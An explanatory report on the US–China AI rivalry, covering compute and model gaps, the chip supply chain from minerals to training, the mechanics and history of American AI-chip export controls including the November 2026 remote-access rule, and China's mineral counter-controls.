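# How rivalry between AI powers affects trade, supply chains and the risk of war

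## The rival powers and the supply chain they share

The United States and China are today's two AI powers, the states that can build or decisively shape the most capable artificial intelligence. Their companies compete to make the best AI models, the trained programs behind chatbots, coding tools and software agents. Their governments compete over the chips that run those models and over whose technology other countries will adopt, and each treats the other's progress as a matter of national security. Since 2022 Washington has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which are made to train or run large models. Beijing has restricted exports of minerals that chipmakers and their suppliers need.

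Both countries still draw on the same supply chain, which also runs through Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and, increasingly, the Gulf states. A measure that one country takes against the other therefore tends to hurt companies in third countries, and sometimes its own companies.

### How the two powers compare

American companies make the most capable models. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures trends in AI, combines the results of many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one index. Every model at the frontier of that index since 2023 has come from the United States. Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a gap ranging from four to 14 months. Estimates from autumn 2026 fall within that range. *In A.I. Race, U.S. Models Have the Edge*, a New York Times report by Volz and Metz (2026), puts the gap at around six months, and Dan Wang puts it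 at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

Other comparisons make the gap look almost closed. In April, Caixin Global (2026) reported from Stanford University's AI Index that 2.7% separated the best American and Chinese models. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the state-owned China Daily, put the difference at around 3% and called it the lowest on record, which can only be true if it used a different measure from Stanford's. Percentages of a test score are hard to interpret. If the top scores rise by a few percent in half a year, a 3% deficit is equivalent to a six-month lag. For questions of power, the lag in months is more useful because it shows how long one state can do something the other cannot. That lag may now be growing. Ahmed (2026) wrote in late November, in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*,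 that it could reach nine months as American restrictions tighten.

The gap in compute, the total processing power available for AI, is much wider. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, which draws on customs records, finds that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026), a Taiwanese news report on the same data, gives the American share for the first half of 2026 as 78%. It puts China's share at about 18% by number of chips, so the average AI chip in China must be considerably weaker than the average elsewhere. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) puts the American advantage at nine to one, and Wang puts it at roughly seven to one. All these ratios are approximate because nobody can count smuggled chips exactly. Chinese production will not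 close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute in 2026 as its American rival Nvidia.

China has an advantage over the United States in energy because it has more room to grow, although American data centres used more electricity in 2024. *The Weakest Link*, by Americans for Responsible Innovation, estimates that they used 184 to 231 terawatt-hours, compared with about 140 in China. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, a 2026 study by the research firm Rhodium Group, projects that by 2030 China could power 280 gigawatts of data centres equipped with American hardware, more than double the projected American capacity. Huawei's flagship system needs 2.5 times as much energy as Nvidia's for the same computing, so with Chinese hardware the 280 gigawatts would be equivalent to about 110, which Rhodium Group still considers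 enough to match the United States. China lacks chips, which American companies can get but struggle to power because of crowded grids and slow permits.

American companies also spent five times as much on data centres as Chinese firms in 2022 and 2023, and ten times as much in 2025, according to Rhodium Group. Alibaba plans to invest over $53 billion in AI across three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone, according to Brookings. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects the biggest American technology companies to spend some $670 billion on computing clusters in 2026, about 2% of US national output. Epoch AI estimates that China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

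### One chip from ore to model

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 14 layers and 137 elements. The path of a single Nvidia processor shows the main ones.

The supply chain begins with refined minerals. China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, according to Rhodium Group. Many of these go into the equipment around the chip. Germanium, a by-product of zinc, goes into the cores of the glass fibres that carry data as light. One rack of AI processors can need dozens of times as much fibre cable as an ordinary server rack. The rare earth elements dysprosium and terbium strengthen the magnets inside chipmaking machines. Replacing Chinese supply is slow because a rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to start producing.

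Nvidia, a Californian company that owns no chip factory, designs the processor. Its engineers use specialised design software to arrange billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the arithmetic. American and allied companies have a monopoly on this software.

The factory then prints that design onto silicon, a process called lithography. It coats a silicon disc with photoresist, a light-sensitive chemical whose leading makers are Japanese, and projects the pattern onto it. Other machines etch the pattern into the disc or deposit new material, and the factory repeats the cycle dozens of times to build up the chip in layers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print with it. Tokyo Electron in Japan and several American firms make many of the other tools.

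The factory itself most likely belongs to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates chips to other firms' designs. China's closest equivalent, SMIC, cannot buy the most advanced tools and has trouble getting past the "7-nanometre" generation without ruining a large part of each batch. TSMC and South Korea's Samsung are already moving to 2 nanometres and below. (The labels name generations of manufacturing; a smaller number means denser and more efficient chips.)

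A processor is useless for large models without high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside it and supply it with data quickly enough to keep it working. A shortage of this memory may limit Huawei's production of AI chips. Rhodium Group calculates that even with poor manufacturing yields, China could make enough processor dies, the bare pieces of silicon, for about 1.2 million Huawei AI chips in 2027, and over 6 million on optimistic assumptions. But the United States has banned sales of high-bandwidth memory to China, and the Chinese firm CXMT has yet to prove that it can mass-produce its own.

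Packaging joins the processor and the memory on a single base. Nearly all advanced AI chips go through this step in Taiwan, wherever their parts come from.

The package then goes into a server, which is installed in a data centre with thousands of others. Most of the owners are American. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates want a larger role in this stage and can offer energy and capital, but the war in Iran has shown the risk of relying on them. Epoch AI judged in April 2026 that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. The tightest limit is chip production, earlier in the chain. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, found in May that it had become a binding constraint on the build-out because new manufacturing capacity takes years to build.

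The last step is training, in which large numbers of chips process huge amounts of text and other data for weeks or months to adjust the billions of numerical values (the "weights") that make up a model. The weights are saved in a file, which a company can keep on its own servers while selling access to the model, as the leading American firms mostly do, or publish for anyone to download, as many Chinese firms do.

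| Step | Leading supplier and share | Chokepoint? | Source for the share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined minerals | China: about 79% of germanium, nearly all dysprosium and terbium | Yes, China | Rhodium Group |
| Design | Nvidia (US): over 60% of the world's AI compute | Yes, United States | Stanford HAI (2026), the AI Index |
| Lithography | ASML (Netherlands): all extreme ultraviolet machines | Yes, Netherlands | Common knowledge in the industry |
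| Fabrication | TSMC (Taiwan): over 11 times the advanced capacity of Huawei and SMIC | Yes, Taiwan | Rhodium Group |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix and Samsung (South Korea): about 85%; Micron (US): 15% | Yes, South Korea and United States | Rhodium Group |
| Packaging | Taiwan: nearly all advanced AI chips | Yes, Taiwan | 何 |
| Data centres | Five US companies: over 70% of AI compute | Partly, United States | Epoch AI |
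| Published models | Chinese developers: 41% of downloads on the Hugging Face platform in 2025; US developers: 31% | No | Rhodium Group |

A chokepoint is a step in the supply chain held by so few suppliers that one state can cut others off. A high market share is not enough, because buyers must also be unable to find or build a substitute in time. Minerals and lithography machines therefore qualify, but published models do not, because nobody can recall a file that users have already downloaded. Liu and Turobov distinguish the country where a firm has its headquarters from the country where production takes place, and they warn that neither connection alone establishes government control. Nvidia, for instance, is subject to American law, but its chips are made in Taiwanese factories that use Dutch and Japanese machines. The United States needs its allies' help to cut off supply at most of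 the chokepoints that favour it, while China can cut off minerals by itself.

### Why governments care

The plainest reason for the rivalry is money. AI could speed up work and invention in almost every industry, and JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) predicts that a company's prospects will depend more and more on whether it builds on the winning country's AI. Parrack treats compute as a measure of how many AI workers a country can run. If both sides' models were equally good, a country with nine times the compute could run about nine times as many AI workers in its offices, laboratories or armed forces.

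Governments also fear that an early lead will last. AI systems already help to build their successors, so the country with the better AI and more chips may improve faster and extend its lead. This reasoning extends to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human across most fields. According to JPMorganChase, the Biden administration assumed that AGI was possible and that the consequences would be irreversible if China got there first, and this tipped its policy towards holding China back. Anthropic has warned that if China catches up, authoritarian governments will shape the rules for AI and use the best models for automated repression. The company competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

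Parrack's estimate suggests that the snowball effect would give the leader a real advantage, though well short of a runaway one. A leading American laboratory with 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart might do research about 1.9 times as fast, because research can't be split neatly among more machines. The advantage disappears if the follower can steal model weights or copy methods, and Parrack thinks American laboratories are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state.

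The military reason is harder to separate from the others because AI is dual-use, meaning the same system serves civilian and military purposes. One example is Anthropic's Mythos model, released to selected organisations in April 2026. According to Rhodium Group, it became very good at finding software flaws as its general ability improved, without being deliberately trained for cybersecurity. A bank can use such a discovery to repair its systems, but an intelligence service can use it to break into someone else's. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese security company 360, described China's position as "one-way transparency", in which Americans can see Chinese weaknesses but China cannot see American ones.

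This creates the conditions for a security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. If Washington limits chip sales only to keep advanced weapons out of Chinese hands, Beijing could still see a plan to keep China weak and respond by funding its own chip industry and building its own cyber tools. Washington then sees a rival arming itself and tightens the limits. This can happen even if neither government wants a conflict. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI makes the problem worse because it is much harder to count than planes or missiles, so each side has to guess what the other has.

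The dilemma does not explain everything China does, because some of its effort comes from ambition it would have had anyway. In 2017, five years before the main American chip controls, Beijing announced a plan to become the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030.

### Is it a race?

American officials often say so. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. The Trump administration titled its 2025 AI Action Plan *Winning the race*, and in September 2026 Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

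Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is running the same race. They do not see the secrecy and technology controls that marked the nuclear arms race, and they find little public sign that Beijing is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They add that Washington has repeatedly loosened its chip controls, which a government would be unlikely to do if it believed everything depended on winning. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher they quote, goes further, arguing that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues note that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which stand to gain from competitive policies.

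Beijing openly promotes the use of AI. Its "AI+" programme aims for AI agents, devices and applications to reach 70% penetration across the economy by 2027. According to JPMorganChase, the United States expects to win through the most capable models, while China expects to win through cheap, good-enough models that spread through factories and foreign markets.

This evidence has a serious weakness, though, because a state that is short of chips will emphasise cheap models and wide use whether or not it would prefer to lead at the frontier. China's leading developers say that a lack of compute holds them back, and some plainly want to build AGI. In a July 2026 memo to staff, Tang Jie, founder of Zhipu AI, restated the company's commitment to that goal. Rhodium Group thinks Mythos has made Beijing more interested in the frontier too. A government's public conduct does not show what it would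 do with more chips, or what it is doing in secret.

"Race" is a fair word for the competition between AI companies, which chase the same benchmark scores and buy as many chips as they can. It describes the rivalry between the two governments poorly, because there is little evidence that China's is racing to build superintelligence. Using the word can also do harm, through the same security dilemma described earlier. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if it comes to believe that the United States already is.

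Even without a sprint, the rivalry can disrupt trade and raise the risk of war. Restrictions on chips, tools and minerals interrupt business directly and invite retaliation. Dependence on the shared supply chain raises the stakes of a war, especially one over Taiwan, which China claims and whose factories both powers need. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. A sudden shift in capability could also tempt the stronger side to use force while its advantage lasts, or frighten the weaker side into striking before the gap becomes permanent.

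## How American controls on AI chips work

An American company needs a government licence to sell an advanced AI chip to a Chinese buyer. This requirement is an export control, a law that forbids selling certain goods or technology abroad without a licence. The regulations that define which chips are advanced and which buyers are Chinese run to hundreds of pages. The newest rule, from November 2026, is 132 pages long and deals largely with chips that never enter China.

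### From the law to a licence

The controls rest on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gave the president lasting power to control exports of dual-use goods. The Commerce Department exercises that power through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules and issues the licences. Most American agencies have to publish a proposal and collect comments before a rule takes effect, but the act lets the bureau skip that step. It did so in November, as Johnson reported in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). Anyone who wilfully breaks the rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

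Suppose a server maker wants to sell 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips to a company in Malaysia that rents out computing power. The H100 came out in 2022, and developers used it to train many of the leading models of the next two years.

A seller must first establish whether American law covers the goods. It clearly covers a chip made in Arizona, but TSMC makes H100s in Taiwan, and they could travel to Malaysia without entering the United States. The foreign direct product rule addresses this by extending American export law to certain foreign-made goods if they are the direct product of American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Practically every advanced chip factory uses American tools, so the rule covers almost every advanced AI chip in the world, including one that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC.

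The seller then checks the chip's performance against a threshold, which the H100 exceeds by a wide margin. Gaming cards and phone processors usually fall below it.

Whether a chip needs a licence then depends on its destination. The regulations sort countries into lettered groups, and the important one for chips is Country Group D:5, which covers countries under an American arms embargo. It has more than 20 members, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Other groups cover countries that concern the US government for reasons such as missile technology, and advanced chips need a licence for most of those too. Malaysia was in none of these groups, so until November 2026 the destination alone would not have made a licence necessary.

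A sale may still need a licence because of who the buyer is. Since November 2023 sellers have needed a licence to supply any company that is headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, or whose ultimate parent is, wherever the chips are going. A Malaysian subsidiary of a Beijing firm therefore counts as Chinese. Some exporters thought this requirement had lapsed in 2025, but the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) stated in May that it had not. The seller must also check whether the buyer is on the Entity List, the government's blacklist of foreign companies and institutions, and ask what the buyer will do with the chips, since some uses, such as weapons development, require a licence in their own right.

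Many of these controls depend on what the seller knows. In export law, "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller who ignores obvious warning signs is still liable. But a seller whose customer lies convincingly may not have broken any rule.

If the sale needs a licence, Commerce reviews the application together with the Defense, State and Energy departments. The published licensing policy largely determines the outcome. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the application unless the applicant gives them an exceptional reason to approve it. Under "case-by-case review", they judge each application individually, which gives whichever administration is in office wide discretion.

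### Measuring a chip

The rules measure a chip's power by its total processing performance (TPP), the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works on. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

989 × 16 = 15,824

It can also perform about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 gives 15,832, nearly the same score. Chips usually work about twice as fast on numbers half as long, so multiplying by the bit length makes the two speeds comparable. If the results differ, the highest one counts. (The formula in the regulations doubles the number of multiply-and-add steps, because each step contains two operations. Nvidia's published speeds already include that doubling.)

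The strictest category covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, as well as chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a performance density of at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip in square millimetres. The density threshold stops buyers from getting round the TPP limit by using large numbers of small, efficient chips. A milder category starts at a TPP of 2,400 with a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of 1,600 with a density of at least 3.2.

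Nvidia designed the H20 to slip underneath all of these limits so that it could go on selling in China. The H20 performs about 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second:

148 × 16 = 2,368

Nvidia's H20 has a total processing performance (TPP) of 2,368, just under the 2,400 threshold. Its die measures roughly 814 square millimetres, so its performance density, which is TPP divided by die area, is about 2.9, just under the threshold of 3.2. The H20's TPP is 15% of the H100's.

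For some work, the H20 is much better than its TPP indicates. TPP measures arithmetic, which matters most in training, but a chip answering users' questions often spends more time waiting for data. To produce each word, it must read the model's active weights from memory. If those weights take up 40 gigabytes, an H20, which reads 4,000 gigabytes per second, can read them 100 times a second, while an H100, which reads 3,350, can do so about 84 times. So when serving one user at a time, the weakened H20 can be faster than the banned H100. With many users at once, the H100's stronger arithmetic becomes useful again. A limit on TPP alone does not cover the H20's advantage in memory bandwidth, the speed of reading from memory, and later American policy took bandwidth into account as well.

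| Nvidia chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | TPP | Memory bandwidth (gigabytes per second) | Sales from the United States to China, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Licence needed |
| H100 | 989 | 15,824 | 3,350 | Licence needed, case-by-case review possible |
| H200 | 989 | 15,824 | 4,800 | Licence needed, case-by-case review possible |
| B200 | 2,250 | 36,000 | 8,000 | Presumption of denial |

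### Four years of changing rules

The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the first broad controls on 7 October 2022. They covered advanced computing chips, the machines that make them, and supercomputers, as its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts. A chip needed a licence only if it was both powerful and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded with the H800, which matched the H100's computing power but had slower connections to other chips. Nvidia could legally sell it to China for about a year.

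In October 2023 the bureau replaced connection speed in the test with TPP and performance density, which ended sales of the H800. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* (2023), a trade-law firm's summary, describes the purpose as closing loopholes in the previous year's rules. The changes took effect on 17 November, together with the requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Nvidia then brought out the H20. In December 2024 the bureau turned to the parts of the supply chain around the processor and restricted high-bandwidth memory. The Federal Register's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (2024) records that the same package extended American law further over foreign-made goods.

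On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration announced its most ambitious chip control, the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced chips to any country, with broad exemptions for close allies and limits on how many chips most other countries could buy. China would have stayed shut out. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (2025), the rule also covered the weights of unpublished models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the first American export control on AI models themselves. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* paired the restrictions with easier terms for destinations that officials trusted. Industry and allied governments objected, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the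 rule.

Trump's policy on China changed direction twice in 2025. In April the government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20, and other chips with similar memory or connection speeds, to China. In July the government promised to grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give it 15% of the revenue from those sales. In December Trump said that he would allow sales of the H200, a far stronger chip than the H20, in return for 25%.

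The Federal Register (2026) published the resulting policy on 15 January 2026. Chips with a total processing performance (TPP) below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second became eligible for case-by-case review if the seller ships them from the United States to China or Macau. The H200 and H100 both fall within these limits, so the H100, which Washington had kept out of China since 2022, no longer faces near-automatic refusal. Shipments from third countries and sales to Chinese companies' sites outside China still face a presumption of denial.

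The Federal Register lists the conditions applicants must meet. They must show that the sale will not delay deliveries to American customers or take factory capacity away from them. The Chinese buyer must screen its own customers to keep unauthorised users from accessing the chips remotely. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export. Since the chips come from Taiwan, they pass through American customs first, and the government collects its 25% there as an import tariff. Total shipments of a product, such as the H200, to China and Macau may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

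### The remote-access rule of November 2026

All of these rules controlled the movement of chips, so a Chinese developer could still rent remote access to the same chips it was not allowed to buy. An engineer in Shanghai could train a model on processors in Malaysia, with only data crossing the Chinese border. Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a law firm's alert, traces the legal basis for this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which the bureau concluded that providing computing power through the cloud was not subject to export rules. The bureau repeated this in 2014. Both opinions were written before frontier AI was a concern, but they stayed in place.

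The bureau released its answer on 16 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which takes effect while the public is still commenting on it. It came into force three days later. The rule (RIN 0694-AK50) calls ordinary AI chips "Super Intelligence" semiconductors because a presidential order has replaced the term "artificial intelligence" in official use.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced AI chips abroad to get a licence if they know that the chips will go into a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a covered customer. The requirement depends on what the hardware is for, and the bureau did not declare that renting out computing power is itself an export. A covered customer is any company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's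 headquarters, are in a D:5 country or Macau. A Chinese company is therefore covered even if it has an office in Singapore.

"Significant" means more than 12 million aggregate TPP. Early news reports gave this figure, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a legal analysis of the text, locates it in the new section 744.24 of the regulations. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of the individual chips, the same method that the bureau already used for licence applications, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile. In H100s the threshold is:

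12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758

With the newer B200 it takes only about 333 chips.

The data centre in the Malaysian example has 1,000 H100s. If it rents 700 of them to a Chinese AI developer, it provides about 11.1 million TPP and stays below the threshold. If it rents 800, it provides 12.7 million and exceeds the threshold. Splitting the contract between two buildings doesn't avoid the threshold if they are "linked data centres", which share resources and balance work between them as one system. It is less clear how to count several Chinese customers at the same site, because the bureau's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Morrison Foerster advise businesses to address both the threshold and the way computing power is added up in their comments.

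The 12 million threshold keeps rented frontier training under government review but leaves room for a model that is capable by the standards of two years ago. At 40% of peak speed, a realistic rate for training, a cluster of 758 H100s, which is about the size the threshold allows, would need more than ten years to perform the 10²⁶ operations at which the AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled a model's weights. That is too slow for training a frontier model. But the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that the main training of its V3 model, which drew worldwide attention in the winter of 2024–25, took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s. The same training would take roughly five months on 758 H100s.

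The rule still applies to chips after their first sale. A data centre that bought its processors to serve Malaysian customers needs a licence if it later wants to rent computing power above the threshold to a Chinese company, even if it had no part in the original export. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to covered customers have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Operators that continue without one risk future export restrictions. The Bureau of Industry and Security will decide applications case by case, so Chinese customers can keep renting large clusters if it approves.

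Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must all investigate their customers, including who owns them directly and indirectly. This can be slow when the customer is a new company with shareholders in two other countries. The data-centre requirement makes only one exemption based on what customers do, for those running commercial recommender systems, which shops and social networks use to choose what to show each user. The bureau exempts them because it says these systems do not pose the same threat to national security.

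A separate part of the rule covers Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The bureau considers all five to have a higher-than-normal risk of diversion, meaning that controlled goods are resold or moved to a buyer who is not allowed to have them. Sellers now need a licence to send advanced AI chips to these countries even if no Chinese company is involved, so the Malaysian sale in the example needs one whoever rents the chips. Companies with American headquarters are exempt as long as the exporter files reports, which are monthly according to Stan's *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (2026). Microsoft can therefore equip a data centre in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian firm can.

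The commerce secretary can add countries to the list. If a country's government tolerates evasion, Washington may restrict imports from that country or downgrade its status in the export-control system. Singapore's ministries responded that they "do not condone" using ties to Singapore to get round other countries' laws, and began consulting companies about the effects (EconoTimes, *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide*, 2026).

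When a manufacturer such as TSMC makes an advanced processor for another firm, it must presume that the processor is a controlled AI chip unless enough evidence shows otherwise. The new rule gives factories and packaging companies fewer ways to overcome that presumption if the designer comes from a country that needs a licence. This makes it harder for a Chinese designer to order a forbidden chip under a harmless description. The bureau also formally abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

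### Arguments for and against the controls

The case for controls rests on the chokepoints that the United States and its allies hold in chipmaking, which let them block shipments of chips more easily than they could stop an algorithm from spreading. The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that advanced models could help an adversary develop weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyber-espionage and spread disinformation. Limiting an adversary's chips limits the number and quality of the models it can build, so supporters see the controls as protecting both American security and the American lead in AI.

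John Moolenaar, the Republican who chairs the House committee on competition with China, made both claims when he welcomed the November rule. In the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said the most advanced AI chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". That is true of the B200, but the January policy made it possible to sell China hundreds of thousands of H200s.

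The controls also restrict a great deal of harmless activity. The same chip can help design a weapon or run a hospital's software, and the restrictions apply to every Chinese company, whatever its business. The 2018 act directs the government to consider the effect on the American economy and to restrict exports only as far as necessary. Supporters of the controls reply that no foreign inspector could check what a Chinese data centre is doing, and that a civilian company could hand its models to the army later. Their point about verification is fair, but the controls still burden ordinary users and give Beijing the impression that Washington is trying to hold back the whole Chinese economy.

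Opponents in industry add that the controls create a protected market for Chinese chipmakers. If Nvidia can't sell in China, its customers buy from Huawei, and the money pays for Huawei's next chip. The Trump administration used a version of this argument for selling the H20, saying that Chinese developers should remain dependent on American technology. The argument depends on whether American chips would replace Chinese ones or add to them. Huawei's output is now so small compared with Nvidia's that Chinese buyers would probably take both, and each H200 would mostly add to China's total. This could change as Chinese production grows, which would make the objection much stronger.

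Third countries object that the controls also cover trade outside the United States. Under the foreign direct product rule, a Malaysian company may need the US government's permission to buy a Taiwanese-made chip for a Brazilian client. Allies' protests helped to end the AI Diffusion Rule, but the November rule revives part of its approach for five countries.

The purpose of the controls is unclear. The American government banned the H20 as a danger to national security in April 2025, then took 15% of the revenue from it in August, which did not reduce any danger the chip posed. The arrangement is legally awkward because the Constitution prohibits taxes on exports and the 2018 act forbids fees for licence applications. That may explain why the H200 payment takes the form of an import tariff. Beijing can reasonably conclude that the restrictions are open to negotiation, and companies can't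 plan investments around rules that reverse in three months.

The January and November policies are also hard to reconcile. The 500,000 H200s in the earlier example would have about 660 times the computing power at which renting abroad requires a licence. The administration can argue that licensed sales come with testing and customer checks, while much of the rental market had neither. But the United States can act through the owner of a data centre in Malaysia, who could quickly cut off a customer renting its chips, whereas it has no way to switch off an H200 in Shanghai.

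The drafting of the November rule has also raised doubts. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS," a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations told Stan. Morrison Foerster considers some of the rule's statements about the legality of earlier data-centre deals open to challenge, so lawsuits are possible.

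### Where the system leaks

Physical diversion is the oldest problem. Chips are small and valuable, and a buyer with a clean record can resell them to someone without one. The government can check paperwork before a sale much more easily than it can check a warehouse two years later. American investigators suspect that Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, passed advanced Nvidia chips to China. The new licences for five countries should make this route harder to use, but resellers could move the chips through another country instead.

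Another weak point is that the Entity List names particular firms, and a listed firm can set up a new company that is not on it. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security automatically extended the restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed firms. Six weeks later, after a truce in the trade war with China, it suspended this rule. The bureau's *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) set the suspension to end on 9 November 2026 unless the government prolonged it. The gap is narrower for AI chips than for other goods because any company with a Chinese parent needs a licence for them anyway, but this requirement can be enforced only if somebody discovers the parent.

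The remote-access rule also has gaps. A Chinese developer could rent just under 12 million TPP from each of several unconnected providers. Splitting the work this way makes training a single large model slow and awkward, because the chips must constantly exchange results. It hardly affects answering users' questions, which separate machines can do independently. The recommender exemption is hard to police because the same chips can be used to rank videos and to train a chatbot. And because the rule applies to exports and to transfers abroad, it doesn't appear to cover a Chinese customer who rents chips inside the United States.

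Enforcement also depends on political will. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and that Trump said he understood both sides. The bureau issued the remote-access rule on the day Trump left for Asia, where he expected to meet Xi Jinping.

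### What Congress may change

Members of both chambers want to take some of these choices away from the administration. The House has passed a bill by Michael Lawler, a New York Republican, that would bring remote access under export-control law. The November rule does part of this, but it relies on the bureau's power over hardware, and a later administration could withdraw it as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule. A statute would give the bureau direct authority over rentals, which could also settle the question of chips on American soil, but it would not require the bureau to use that authority strictly.

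Senators are considering several further proposals, according to ABC News. One would let Congress review licences for selling advanced AI chips to China, much as it reviews large arms sales. If it had been law in January, the H200 policy would have had to get through a debate in Congress. The proposal would limit the administration's freedom to trade chips for Chinese concessions, and many supporters back it for that reason.

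Another proposal would have the Commerce Department track chips after export. Researchers have suggested doing this by timing signals. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres from the server. Several servers can narrow down the location enough to show that a chip sold to Malaysia is no longer there. Tracking would help against smuggling but not against remote access, which doesn't require moving the chip. It would also give foreign buyers reason to worry about what other information an American chip might send back.

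Another bill would press allies such as the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. American toolmakers complain that they lose business to foreign competitors when only America restricts sales. Matching rules would remove that disadvantage and make the controls harder to avoid, but Dutch and Japanese companies would bear much of the cost of a policy their own governments did not choose.

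## China's counter-controls and the cycle of retaliation

China responds to American restrictions mainly by controlling exports of metals and minerals that Chinese companies refine for most of the world. Chinese exporters need a licence from the Ministry of Commerce to sell these materials abroad, and the ministry can delay or refuse it. In spring 2025, such delays halted car-industry production lines in the United States, Europe and Japan within about two months.

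### How a licence stops a factory

China's power over these materials comes more from its refineries than from its mines. The rare earths are 17 metals, most of them so chemically similar that they are hard to separate. A refinery dissolves the ore and passes it through hundreds of tanks of solvent, because each tank separates the metals only slightly. China had 91% of the world's rare earth refining capacity in 2024, according to S&P Global figures in EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Other countries have ore, but for years the only large American mine sent most of its output to China for refining.

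The ministry decides on licences case by case. The exporter has to name the foreign buyer and state how the buyer will use the material, and Chinese regulations give officials 45 working days, or nine weeks, to decide. If a German factory that makes power-steering motors keeps six weeks' worth of Chinese magnets in stock and the ministry takes the full nine weeks, the factory stands idle for three. Deliveries already at sea postpone the stoppage without shortening it. The carmaker that buys the motors may have to stop too, even if the missing magnets cost only a few euros, because it can't sell a car without steering.

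The trade that China restricts is tiny compared with the damage the restrictions cause. The United States imported about $170 million of rare-earth compounds and metals in 2024, roughly the price of two F-35 fighter jets. Buyers will pay almost any price for a cheap material that an expensive product can't be made without, so a small shortage can multiply the price.

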